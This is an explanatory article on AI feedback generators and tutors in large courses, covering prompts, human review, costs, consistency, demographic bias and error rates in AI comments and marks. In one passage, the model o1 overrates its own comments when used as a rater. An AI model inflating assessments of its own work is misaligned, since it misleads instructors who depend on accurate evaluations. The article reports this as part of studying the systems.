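# AI tutors and AI-generated feedback in large courses: consistency, error checking and instructor oversight

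## How AI feedback works in a large course

Universities and schools use language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, to comment on student work and tutor students in courses too large for staff to do so individually. A feedback generator writes comments on submitted work, while an AI tutor talks with a student about a task or topic. In large courses, teaching assistants (TAs), who are students or junior staff grading and commenting under an instructor, usually do both jobs. The use of language models for this work grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

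### Feedback and grades

Feedback differs from a grade, which places a piece of work on a scale. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines feedback as information from an agent, such as a teacher, a peer, a book or the learner, about a person's performance or understanding. Formative feedback is feedback meant to help the student improve. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) cites a summary of experiments in which students who received only comments made large gains, while those who received only grades, or both grades and comments, made none. Students who received both probably looked at the grade and skipped the comments.

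Hattie and Timperley say good feedback answers three questions for the learner: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" Shute's advice is more practical. A comment should confirm what is right or wrong, then explain it in terms specific to the work and in pieces small enough to use. Hints help, but Shute advises against a series of hints that always ends in the correct answer, because students can abuse it.

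Feedback can also do harm. Hattie and Timperley found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations across twelve meta-analyses, about twice the typical effect of schooling. But the most systematic of the twelve found an average of only 0.38, and 32% of the effects it covered were negative. More feedback therefore doesn't necessarily help, which matters when a machine can write any number of comments. Mihaylova, Norouzi and Hellas (2026), in *It's Complicated*, studied three versions of a feedback generator in a live web development course and found that longer comments were associated with lower correctness on the next submission. They do not claim that length was the cause, and the generator may simply write longer comments on weaker submissions.

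### From submission to comment

The basic mechanism is short enough to follow from end to end. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, ran a field experiment in an upper-level machine learning course and published the full prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. It has four slots:

- the problem as the students received it
- the instructor's own answer, or reference solution
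- the rubric, a written list of the criteria for judging the work
- the student's submission

The fixed instructions above the slots require the model to point out errors and suggest how to address them, in two or three sentences if the work contains mistakes and in one if it does not. They also require it to accept any sound approach, even one that looks nothing like the reference solution. For a given problem, only the last slot changes from one student to the next.

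One problem in the course involved a model that predicts a value ŷ from several inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Students had to work out how the squared error on one data point changes with a single input xᵢ, then explain why the weight wᵢ can stand for that input's importance. The first part has a definite answer, −2wᵢ(y − ŷ), which one student derived correctly but explained poorly. The AI's draft feedback marked the derivative as correct and explained that only wᵢ differs between inputs, because the factor (y − ŷ) is the same for all of them. It suggested that the student say this and drop a weak example. A TA rated the draft four out of five for usefulness. In Hattie and Timperley's terms, the draft covers how the student is doing and where to go next. It also supplies almost all of the missing argument, which does little harm after the work is graded but would spoil the exercise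 for a student still writing.

*A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the lecture slides and readings for passages related to the submission and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system uses no reference solution. *AI-Generated Formative Feedback for Engineering Lab Reports* (Pyle, Ross and Nassehi, 2026) describes software at the University of Bristol that cuts each report into sections and sends the model one rubric criterion at a time, with only the relevant section. For each of the 33 criteria, the model returns a pass or fail, a reason and, where relevant, a quotation from the report as evidence. The model runs on a computer the university owns, so no student work leaves the campus, and a whole report takes about 60 seconds.

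Whatever the design, the model works only from what the prompt contains. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on a statistics mock exam at LMU Munich but had to leave out one task because the study's set-up could not pass the task's graph to the model. Many current models accept images, so such a gap now usually comes from how a course builds its system.

Students may also see only part of the model's output. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) covers a system from CS61A, a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. In one version, the model first picks likely misconceptions from a list that instructors wrote, then writes a comment to address them, and students see only the comment.

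### When the feedback is a conversation

An AI tutor repeats this process at every turn, with a prompt that grows as the student talks. In the campus tutor described in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), the student's browser stores the recent dialogue, up to a fixed length, and sends it with each new question. The software has to work out what a follow-up such as "why is that?" refers to before it can look up the right course material. With this step, follow-up questions reached the intended topic 90–100% of the time in a replay across five courses. The drawback of resending the dialogue is that a wrong statement early in the conversation becomes part of the material for later replies.

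An AI tutor's replies could each pass a check and still leave the student as confused as before, so checks need to cover whole conversations as well as single replies. For single replies, the benchmark *SafeTutors* (2026) includes measures of whether the tutor gives away the answer and whether it is clear. For longer conversations, it measures the whole exchange, including whether the student's misconception shrinks over the turns.

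A conversation also depends on the student starting one. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026) followed 13,037 students at the University of Queensland who were writing practice questions and other study material for their classmates. In one semester, students could request a single, fixed set of AI comments, and the estimated probability of uptake was 14.1%. In the next, they had an optional chat assistant and no comments, and uptake fell to 0.1%. In the last, the software showed comments, prompted students to choose which ones to pursue and opened a conversation about those, and uptake reached 26.2%. The comparison is loose because uptake meant something different in each design, each design had a different cohort, and the last one used a newer model. Still, the 0.1% figure suggests that very few students in a large course will use an AI tutor if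 it is offered only as an optional chat.

### Who sees the comment first

Courses differ most in how the model's feedback reaches students. The simplest arrangement is to send the comment straight to the student, as the Queensland platform did. Bristol did the same for 374 first-year engineering students who had opted in, but they opened their feedback in a workshop with staff present. Staff had also warned them that the feedback on each report contained one or two errors, planted so that students would check it.

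With approval before release, a person reads each AI draft and then sends, edits or replaces it. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the draft appeared only after the TA had finished grading, and the TA could ignore it and send nothing. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a system that TAs used in a large economics course, in which students saw an AI comment only if a TA inserted it. Approval is possible even in live conversation. In the British school trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 17 human tutors checked every message that the tutoring model LearnLM drafted for students. Reading the drafts can take considerable staff time.

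A course can also release comments immediately and have a person check some of them later, called an audit sample, to estimate how often the comments are wrong. The Munich mock exam came close to this. Students received GPT-4's comments directly, and Ippisch and colleagues later examined a subsample for research, to see what kinds of feedback it contained. A course that relied on auditing would need to assign someone to do it and have a way to reach students who had already acted on a bad comment.

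### Why institutions want it

The case for automating feedback is mostly that it saves time, and the comparison by Liu and colleagues is useful because it counts the hours. It covers three computer science courses: an introductory course with 694 students, an operating systems course with 143 and a writing course with 13. Students who took part in the survey saw three unlabelled comments on their own work: one from GPT-4, one from a small model (a version of Llama 3.1 that can run on a laptop) and one from a TA or the instructor.

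The human work in the operating systems course took about 55 hours, made up of 20 hours of TA training (5 hours per TA) and about 35 hours of writing. The paper gives this breakdown in a later passage, but an earlier one lists TA training as 5 hours with "20 hours total" in brackets, which a reader could mistake for the whole job. The stated budget of $2,750 supports the 55-hour total, since it works out at $50 an hour.

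The paper's machine times are also inconsistent. It gives an average of 25–30 seconds per comment, but the small model took 6,435 seconds for 143 students, or 45 seconds each. The 25–30 second average fits only GPT-4, which produced text almost twice as fast.

| Who or what wrote the comments | Students | Total time | Time per student | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAs, operating systems | 143 | 35 h writing, 20 h training | 15 min writing, 23 min with training | about $2,750 |
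| Small model, operating systems | 143 | 1.8 h | 45 s | no fee per comment |
| GPT-4, operating systems | 143 | about 1 h (calculated) | about 25 s | about $500 in fees for all three courses |
| Instructor, writing course | 13 | 4.5 h | 21 min | about $500 |
| Small model, writing course | 13 | 10 min | 45 s | no fee per comment |

These figures somewhat understate the time AI feedback takes, because they count only text generation and leave out the hours spent building the system and reading its output. But the gap is wide enough to remain even after a large correction. If staff spent two minutes reading each comment, that would add just under five hours in the operating systems course, compared with 35 hours of writing. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the speeds and fees describe one set-up at one time.

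Students in the two larger courses most often preferred comments from the cheap small model. In operating systems, 61% of the 80 respondents chose the small model's comment, 24% the TA's and 15% GPT-4's. In the introductory course, 55% of 176 respondents chose the small model's comment and 15% the human one. All seven respondents in the writing course chose the instructor's. Liu and colleagues attribute the low preference for human comments in the introductory course to tight marking deadlines, which left time only for short summaries. Time is probably not the whole explanation, because the TAs in operating systems spent 15 minutes per student writing comments and the writing instructor spent only six minutes more. Respondents valued that the instructor's comments quoted the student's own text and gave page numbers. The survey measured students' preferences, so it doesn't show which comments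 were correct.

In many courses, the alternative to an AI comment is no comment. Written feedback was optional in the course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, and TAs commented on 21.7% of submissions without AI drafts and 32.5% with them. Among submissions with mistakes, about a third got no comment when TAs had no draft, compared with about a sixth when they had one. The drafts helped students but saved the TAs no time overall.

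*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) lists AI's ability to reply within seconds, at any hour and to any number of students, among the strengths that human staff cannot match. The same reasoning applies to the city-wide and national deployments that school authorities have begun to set up.

The University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research* (2026) describes a shift in the instructor's role from "provider of comments" to designer of feedback. In a course of several hundred students, one prompt and one rubric shape every comment, so the instructor's choices affect everyone. It therefore matters which aspects of the feedback become more consistent from one student to the next, and whether mistakes do too. If no person reads the comments before students receive them, there has to be another way to catch errors. Some parts of feedback may still be worth leaving to the instructor, even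 when a laptop can draft them in 45 seconds.

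## What becomes more consistent across learners, and what does not

Feedback can be consistent in three different ways, and a system may manage one without the others.

- Even quality means that feedback is about equally good whichever student receives it. Researchers measure it by having people rate many comments against a rubric, then looking at the spread of the ratings as well as the average.
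- Equal treatment means that work of the same merit gets equivalent feedback, whoever wrote it. The usual test gives a model the same essay several times and changes only what the prompt says about the student.
- Repeatability means that the same work submitted twice gets equivalent feedback. The test is to resubmit identical work and compare the results.

Feedback can be consistent without being useful. A program that sent every student the comment "Good start, add more detail" would be repeatable and treat everyone equally, but the comment would be useless to many of them. A panel of excellent human tutors would give every student good comments but would never give the same comment twice.

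### Nine teaching assistants and one model

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* gives the most direct evidence on how consistent feedback quality is. Researchers at the University of Illinois took 90 student answers from an introductory Python course with about 300 students a semester. Each answer tried to explain in plain English what a short piece of code does. The course normally tells students only whether they are right and shows them a sample answer, because it lacks the staff to do more.

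Nine TAs each commented on 30 of the answers, so every answer received three human comments. OpenAI's o1 wrote one comment on each of the 90 answers. The TAs and the model had nearly the same instructions: recognise what the student got right, point out the main mistakes, suggest an improvement, avoid giving the answer and speak directly to the student. Three of the researchers then rated every comment without knowing whether a TA or the model had written it. They gave up to two points for each instruction, and each comment's score out of 10 used the median of their ratings.

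One student had described, line by line, some code that prints two numbers in ascending order. A comment that scored 10 told the student they had understood the comparison and asked them to summarise its overall effect. A comment that scored 5 didn't mention anything the student had got right and gave away that the code always prints the smaller number first.

| Who or what wrote the comments | Mean score | Words per comment | Semesters as TA |
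|---|---|---|---|
| TA 7 | 9.63 | 65 | 4 |
| TA 4 | 8.67 | 37 | 1 |
| o1 | 8.50 | 61 | n/a |
| TA 1 | 8.23 | 22 | 1 |
| TA 2 | 8.10 | 29 | 1 |
| TA 5 | 8.00 | 21 | 1 |
| TA 8 | 7.80 | 83 | 1 |
| TA 3 | 7.77 | 20 | 4 |
| TA 6 | 7.03 | 22 | 5 |
| TA 9 | 5.97 | 18 | 2 |

The nine TAs averaged 7.9, only about 0.6 points below the model. The difference is clearer in the share of comments that scored 8 or more, which the raters generally found acceptable. 79% of the model's comments reached that level, compared with 62% of the TAs'. Two TAs had higher averages than the model, and every TA, including TA 9, outscored it on some answers.

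The TAs' experience had almost no correlation with their scores, and their habits explained more of the differences between them. TA 7, who was also a co-instructor with an interest in teaching methods, covered all five points every time. TA 9, who had done a lot of right-or-wrong grading for the course, tended to write "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution. TA 8 wrote the longest comments but gave away too much. The TAs had no training beyond the written instructions, and some of these habits look easy to correct. Much of the model's consistency may therefore come from following instructions consistently, which also earns points on the rubric.

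The comparison covers only one kind of short task in one course. The model, o1, dates from late 2024, so a current model might do better. The TAs had no deadline, which probably made their comments better than they would be in a busy marking week. Pairs of raters agreed moderately on the total score, with a weighted kappa of 0.55 to 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All the scores reported above come from human raters, because o1 overrated its own comments when the researchers used it as a rater. The model wrote only one comment per answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a second attempt would be as good.

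### Less variation, but a common bias

Even if all the comments are about equally good, they may all lean the same way. Statisticians separate this shared error (bias) from differences between readers (variance). Suppose feedback includes an estimate of how strong a draft is. Let m be the right value, X the estimate a particular reader gives, and μ the average of X over all the readers a student might get. The bias is μ − m, and the variance is the average of (X − μ)².

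The error in any one estimate splits into two parts:

X − m = (X − μ) + (μ − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (X − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(μ − m) + (μ − m)². The middle term averages out to zero, because X falls above and below its own mean in equal measure. That leaves:

average squared error = bias² + variance

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe a draft whose right value is 60 out of 100.

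| | Four TAs | Four runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 52, 58, 62, 68 | 64, 65, 65, 66 |
| Average | 60 | 65 |
| Bias | 0 | 5 |
| Variance | 34 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error | 34 | 25.5 |

By this measure the model is better. But it scores every draft like this one about five points too high, and students won't discover the error by comparing scores with classmates. With the TAs, a student who got 52 may well find a classmate who got 68 for similar work and ask why.

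A second opinion also reduces error much more with TAs than with the model. Averaging the estimates of two randomly chosen TAs halves the variance and brings the average squared error down to 17, below the model's 25.5. Averaging two runs of the model only brings its error down to 25.25. Over a degree, a student's luck with TAs partly evens out because they have many of them, but a bias common to every assignment remains.

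In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, and had each model mark 165 of them five times. On a scale of 100, the repeated marks had a standard deviation of 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.73 for GPT-5.4. But all three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, their marks were 11.6 higher than the human marks for assignments that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 lower for first-class assignments (70 and above).

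Using several models did not solve the problem because the models all had it. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. Warning the models about the tendency and telling them to use the full scale did not make any of them more accurate.

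Human marks are also imperfect. A very high or very low mark is partly luck, so any second marker would tend to give a mark nearer the middle. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Correlations between human markers on comparable work range from 0.47 to 0.93, which implies that a 10-mark gap between two assignments would shrink to about 5 to 9 marks with a second human marker whose marks were equally spread out. With the models, it shrank to 2.5 or 3. A model with this bias would probably also write comments that are too positive about weak work and not positive enough about strong work, though this is an inference from its marks.

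### Submitting the same work twice

AI marks can vary more than the near-identical ones in that experiment. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Corsi and colleagues set it to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely word every time, but this does not guarantee the same result. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a version of Llama that the researchers had trained for the task gave the same scores every time at temperature zero, but GPT-4 did not. A course that uses a provider's model over the internet cannot control how the provider runs it.

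AI marks can vary much more between runs for essays than for short answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports six runs of DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero on 60 physics scripts. Marks for short answers hardly changed, but only about 10% of essays, marked out of 20, got the same mark in all six runs. The model ranked the essays fairly consistently from run to run, with a correlation of about 0.85, but its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the human ranking. A course that checked only for repeatability would have missed this disagreement with human markers.

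Repeatability also depends on whether one compares total scores, pass or fail results, or class averages. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports four gradings of the same 435 exam scripts. Only 49% of the scripts got the same total every time, but 94.7% got the same pass or fail result. The other 23 students passed or failed depending on the run. The cohort's average score barely changed, so an instructor who compared averages would not have noticed these differences.

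A grader can also look repeatable because it gives nearly everyone top marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models graded projects that other models had written, scoring each final version three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and matched exactly for 12% of projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most exact matches, at 33%, mainly because it gave so many projects the maximum. GPT-6 Luna never gave a project the same score all three times.

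Some published figures make AI grading look more repeatable than a student would find it. *CodEv* (2025), which describes a grading system for programming assignments, reports a reliability above 0.97 for four models that each graded the same work 20 times. But that figure is for the average of the 20 gradings, and a student normally gets only one. By the standard conversion formula, a reliability of 0.97 for an average of 20 gradings corresponds to about 0.62 for a single grading. The reliabilities reported by Corsi and colleagues, 0.968 to 0.999, are for single gradings.

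All these results concern marks. There is much less evidence about comments, which are also harder to compare because two comments can give the same advice in different words or identify different real flaws. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) tested GPT-4o on essays by graduate students writing in a second language, changing one part of the prompt or the model version at a time. Scores stayed stable, with an agreement rate of at least 0.81. The researchers compared the comments using measures of text similarity from machine translation, which don't establish whether the advice was equivalent.

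Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, came closer to a true test of repeatability for comments. They resubmitted 300 unchanged school essays to six models and measured how much the two sets of feedback differed in meaning. The average distance was between 0.15 and 0.21, where 0 means no difference. The feedback did change, but the distance doesn't show whether a student would have revised the essay differently. Someone would have to read pairs of comments side by side to judge that.

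### The same essay from different students

Research has found that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Early evidence suggested that AI feedback can also depend on who the student is. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test by Melissa Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical writing when the prompt gave a different race, social class or type of school for the student.

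In *Marked Pedagogies*, the fullest experiment on comments, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models the same 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. In the basic prompt, they told the model to act as an English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. In other versions, they added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation". They then looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

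| What the prompt said about the student | Compared with | Words that became more common | Words that became less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | no description | spelling, vocabulary, tense | evidence, argument, counterargument |
| Learning disability | no description | great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, vague |
| Black | White | experience, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
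| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, counterargument |
| Female | male | love, empathy, feel | specific, detail, data |

Some of the changes were crude. GPT-3.5 wrote, in feedback to one student, that community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders". Others would be hard to spot in a single comment. When an essay was labelled as the work of an English language learner, the feedback included reasonable corrections to spelling and grammar, but fewer comments on the argument than the same essay received without the label.

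Tan and colleagues also measured the size of the shifts. For each label, they took the 20 words that best distinguished its feedback and counted how often those words appeared. With the English-learner label, the share of these words rose from 4.9% to about 8.7%, and with the Black label it rose from 1.0% to about 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked words that were more common in that feedback. In the prompt, the researchers also invited the models to adapt to the student, and simpler sentences may suit some students with a learning disability. It is much harder to justify saying less about evidence because a student is Hispanic. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

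Newer models differ in whether their feedback changes with a description of the student. Du and colleagues told six models that an essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B changed with the description, while feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not. In the examples that the researchers read closely, the feedback more often offered choices to boys and gave orders to girls.

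The sizes of these effects are less certain, because the paper compares them with a baseline made by shuffling feedback. For GPT-5 mini, two sets of feedback on the same unchanged essays were 0.1610 apart, and the shuffled baseline was 0.1612. If shuffling pairs up feedback on unrelated essays, as the description suggests, feedback on the same essay should have been much closer than that. Which models reacted and which didn't is probably more informative than the exact effect sizes.

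AI tutors show gaps too. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five tutors teach the same simulated student, a small language model, and changed only the description of the student that each tutor received. Another model judged each of the tutor's turns on points such as whether it recognised the mistake and guided the student in steps. The researchers scored gaps from 0 (no consistent difference) to 1 (every difference in the same direction), and treated 0.10 as large enough to matter.

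The largest gaps were in physics and involved language and immigration. Telling the tutor whether English was the student's first language produced an average gap of 0.28 for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. Gender and family income generally mattered less. The weakest tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, had the smallest gaps when the prompt stated the student's background, so more capable models were not fairer. Another tutor, a general model with extra training in tutoring, had a larger first-language gap than the original model in all three subjects.

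These averages measure the size of the differences but not their direction, so they show that second-language students got different tutoring but not that it was worse. Because the differences are absolute, random variation inflates the averages instead of cancelling out. Simulated students may also react differently from real teenagers.

Real second-language writers are harder to study because their essays differ from other essays in more than a label. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examines whether a model could tell from an essay that the writer was not a native speaker. When it guessed correctly, its scoring errors for those writers were larger overall, although the relationship varied between essay topics and reversed in one of them. Corsi and colleagues found that the combined marks of their three models were related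 to 20 of 33 surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks were related to only five. Averaging the models' marks reduces noise and makes such links easier to detect, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, a model that gives more weight to surface language could disadvantage second-language writers without being told who they are.

For a course, the practical step is to keep names and personal details out of the prompt. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels, and the labels often had about ten times the effect of the students' actual characteristics, so removing labels should prevent most of the measured effect. Mahinpei and colleagues' published four-slot prompt already contains nothing about the student except the submission. The risk is greater in products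 that connect to a school's student records and advertise personalised feedback.

### Steady feedback or feedback that fits the student

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* argues that adequate, immediate feedback for every student might produce more learning than better feedback that reaches only some. This is a prediction, because the researchers rated comments and did not measure learning.

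There is a good case for it. Students rarely choose their TA, and seven of the nine TAs in that experiment scored below the model on average. A poor comment can also lead a student to make an answer worse. The researchers noticed that students who learn only that an answer is wrong sometimes change the parts that were right. And many students in large courses get no comment at all, a problem that AI drafts reduced in the machine learning course described earlier.

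One objection is that uniform comments fit individual students less well. In *Should faculty use AI for feedback and assessment?*, the writing instructor jstrainor doubts that more but slightly worse feedback helps anyone, since students already find teachers' comments hard to interpret. jstrainor thought the AI-generated questions about first-year students' drafts were pretty good, but the students found them boring. One student preferred the instructor's questions because "it's nice to know you are reading us."

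*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the objection. It compares instructors' comments on student answers with comments from three models. The instructors were more critical of weaker work, and about a third of their comments were negative in tone. More than 80% of the models' comments were positive, and neither their tone nor their length changed much with the quality of the work. For the weakest answers, instructors named a misconception in 31.5% of their comments. The models did so in only 5–7% of theirs, and mostly listed what the answer had or had not mentioned.

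Models also adjust their feedback less than a teacher does as a student's work develops. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compares six models with an experienced teacher. Between drafts, the teacher significantly changed how often they used five types of comment, such as praise or corrections. The best model did so for three types, and some models did so for none.

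AI comments can still be specific to a student's essay. In *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) showed five TAs AI comments on essays that they had already graded. One student had claimed that fish are a "non-rival" good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. The TA had only corrected the term, and the course's stock comment told the student to discuss rivalry in the context of the article. The AI comment explained that tuna is a finite resource, so one person's consumption leaves less for everyone else. The TA thought the AI comment was probably the best of the three.

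The TAs also saw that the system, which checked each essay against one rubric criterion at a time, sometimes rejected correct answers that used different words from the rubric. For example, a student might describe a fall in demand as a leftward shift of the demand curve. Applying a rubric literally treats every essay the same way, but it can penalise students who express a correct idea in their own words.

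AI comments can respond closely to what a student wrote while adjusting too little to how the student is doing. In the experiments on equal treatment, the models did adjust, but to race, gender and language labels. The studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a course can't assume that a model that personalises its feedback is responding to the right things.

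The case for steady, adequate feedback is strongest for first attempts at short tasks with a known answer, where a student who is nearly right mostly needs to be told what is missing. It is weaker for students with a misunderstanding, who may get a pleasant comment that doesn't identify the problem. Better design might partly fix this. The Berkeley system described earlier makes the model pick likely misconceptions from the instructors' list before it writes anything, and the low rates in *Beyond Score Accuracy* may partly reflect prompts that had no instruction to give a diagnosis.

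## Errors in AI feedback and how one fault reaches many students

AI feedback can be pleasant but leave a misunderstanding in place, and it can also contain errors. The most thorough count of errors comes from the statistics course at LMU Munich, where 70 students took a mock exam in January 2024 and received feedback from GPT-4. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined all 2,389 messages. Although GPT-4 had the instructor's solution to every question, 167 messages (7.0%) contained at least one error.

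### Kinds of error

A single message can contain more than one of these errors.

- A false alarm reports a mistake that the student did not make. Ten Munich students correctly said that households spend an extra 0.3021 euros on vacations for each extra euro of income. GPT-4 told them they were wrong, probably because the instructor's solution gave the amount as 30 cents.
- A missed error overlooks or praises a mistake that the student did make. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) examines comments that students had voted on. In seven cases, the model had found nothing wrong with a program that was failing its tests.
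- A wrong explanation gives a false reason or teaches a false idea. Six Munich messages implied that the Spearman correlation suits only continuous variables, although it also works for ranked data.
- Invented content refers to something that isn't in the work or the task. One Munich question had a table about dog and cat owners, and GPT-4 brought in birds and fish.
- Giving the answer away does the student's remaining thinking for them. In an example from *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, a student wrote that some code computes "the average of the function". The comment supplied exactly what was missing, that the average is of the function's parameter.
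- A comment outside the rubric applies a standard that the course did not set. In 12 cases in the programming study, the model criticised code that followed the course's own examples.
- Unsuitable tone or pacing covers comments that may be true but are badly judged for that student at that moment. GPT-4 wrote "Good work" to a Munich student whose answer was incomplete, and an AI tutor can offer a hint before the student has had time to think.

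Students can spot some of these errors more easily than others. Someone who wrote 0.3021 euros will probably recognise 30 cents as the same amount, although an unsure student may not. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent but false explanations of statistical concepts, which give students no such clue. It is also hard for students to notice when feedback misses their mistakes, because they have little reason to question praise. Ippisch and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback that confirmed wrong answers was especially harmful for this reason.

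Papers often report a single rate of "hallucination", which combines several of these errors. NCIEA (2025), a US organisation that works on educational assessment, uses the term for output that is factually incorrect, irrelevant or unverifiable, even when it sounds fluent and confident. That definition covers false alarms, wrong explanations and invented content, but not an accurate comment that gives the answer away, so a system with a low hallucination rate could still spoil an exercise.

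### How often AI feedback is wrong

In Munich, 7.0% of the messages contained an error. The average student received 34 messages, or about 2.4 faulty ones. Most of the errors also reached students who needed help. About 11% of the messages about incorrect answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of those about correct answers.

The researchers counted anything that might confuse a student in their first statistics course, including single words that GPT-4 had translated badly into German. The share of messages that taught something false was therefore lower than 7.0%. However, one researcher screened all the messages and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so the count omits any errors the first overlooked. The course used the feedback platform without modifying it, with a general prompt and a 2023 version of GPT-4.

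*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) covers a Python course at a US university in autumn 2025. When a student's program failed the course's tests, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, sometimes wrote a short hint and sometimes wrote a new test case, which is an input that should make the program fail, together with the correct output. The prompt contained the problem and the student's code but no reference solution.

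AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on handwritten midterm exams in a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. Students wrote in a mix of Arabic and English and drew some of their answers. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked the model's comments on 20 papers.

| System | What the rate counts | Result | Who or what judged it |
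|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, statistics exam | messages about answers | 7.0% contained an error | two researchers |
| GPT-4o mini, Python course | hints | 2.0% incorrect, 5.4% vague | GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Python course | test cases | 24% false alarms, 10% no effect | running the code |
| Claude Opus 4.6, handwritten exam | comments on answers that lost marks | 7.2% not accurate | the instructor |
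| Claude Opus 4.6, handwritten exam | comments on answers with full marks | 2.2% not accurate | the instructor |

The two rates for GPT-4o mini are far apart even though it was looking at the same kind of work. A test case counted as a false alarm if the instructor's correct program also failed it, which meant the test was wrong. A test case must be exactly right, and running it reveals any mistake, whereas a hint can be roughly right, and this study used another model to judge whether it was. Model judges can be lenient, so the 2.0% rate for hints may be too low.

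Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer than the GPT-4 version used in Munich, but it had a harder task, so the similar rates don't mean that models have stopped improving. It had to assess handwriting, two languages and drawings rather than typed answers, and AlGhamdi found that drawing questions were the least reliable on most measures. In both studies, students who had lost marks were more likely to get inaccurate feedback than students who had got everything right.

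Results from 2023 and 2024 look worse, although part of the difference comes from the unit of counting. Jia, Cui and colleagues, in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, had people label GPT-4's feedback on software project reports in 2024 and found hallucinated content in 23.5% of its sentences. This rate can't be compared directly with the 7.0% in Munich, which counts messages. If each sentence in a five-sentence message had a 23.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 1 − 0.765⁵, or 74%, of messages would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower, but still well above 23.5%.

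*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises a 2023 experiment by Balse and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 explained the mistakes in 30 student programs. Half of the explanations contained at least one false statement, a third missed at least one mistake, and only a third were completely correct. Yet when TAs ranked the explanations without knowing who had written them, GPT-3.5's average rank was almost the same as that of the best human writer. Since even the TAs didn't rank GPT-3.5's explanations lower, beginners would have had little chance of noticing the errors.

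Early models were also prone to false alarms. The same review describes a test of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 52 Java programs that might contain timing errors. The models found nearly all the real errors, but at most 44% of the errors they reported were real.

In some newer systems, the more common weakness is failing to mention a problem, as with the models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* that rarely named a misconception. A study that counted only false statements would miss these omissions, because feedback could leave out a problem without saying anything false.

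### Accurate feedback that teaches less

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers also warned that there is too little evidence on AI tutors, which the British government plans to provide to disadvantaged students.

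A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), describes a University of Cambridge trial that may be the same study. Researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to use an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, get one-to-one help from a teacher, or use a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, and the analysis used answers from 149 of them.

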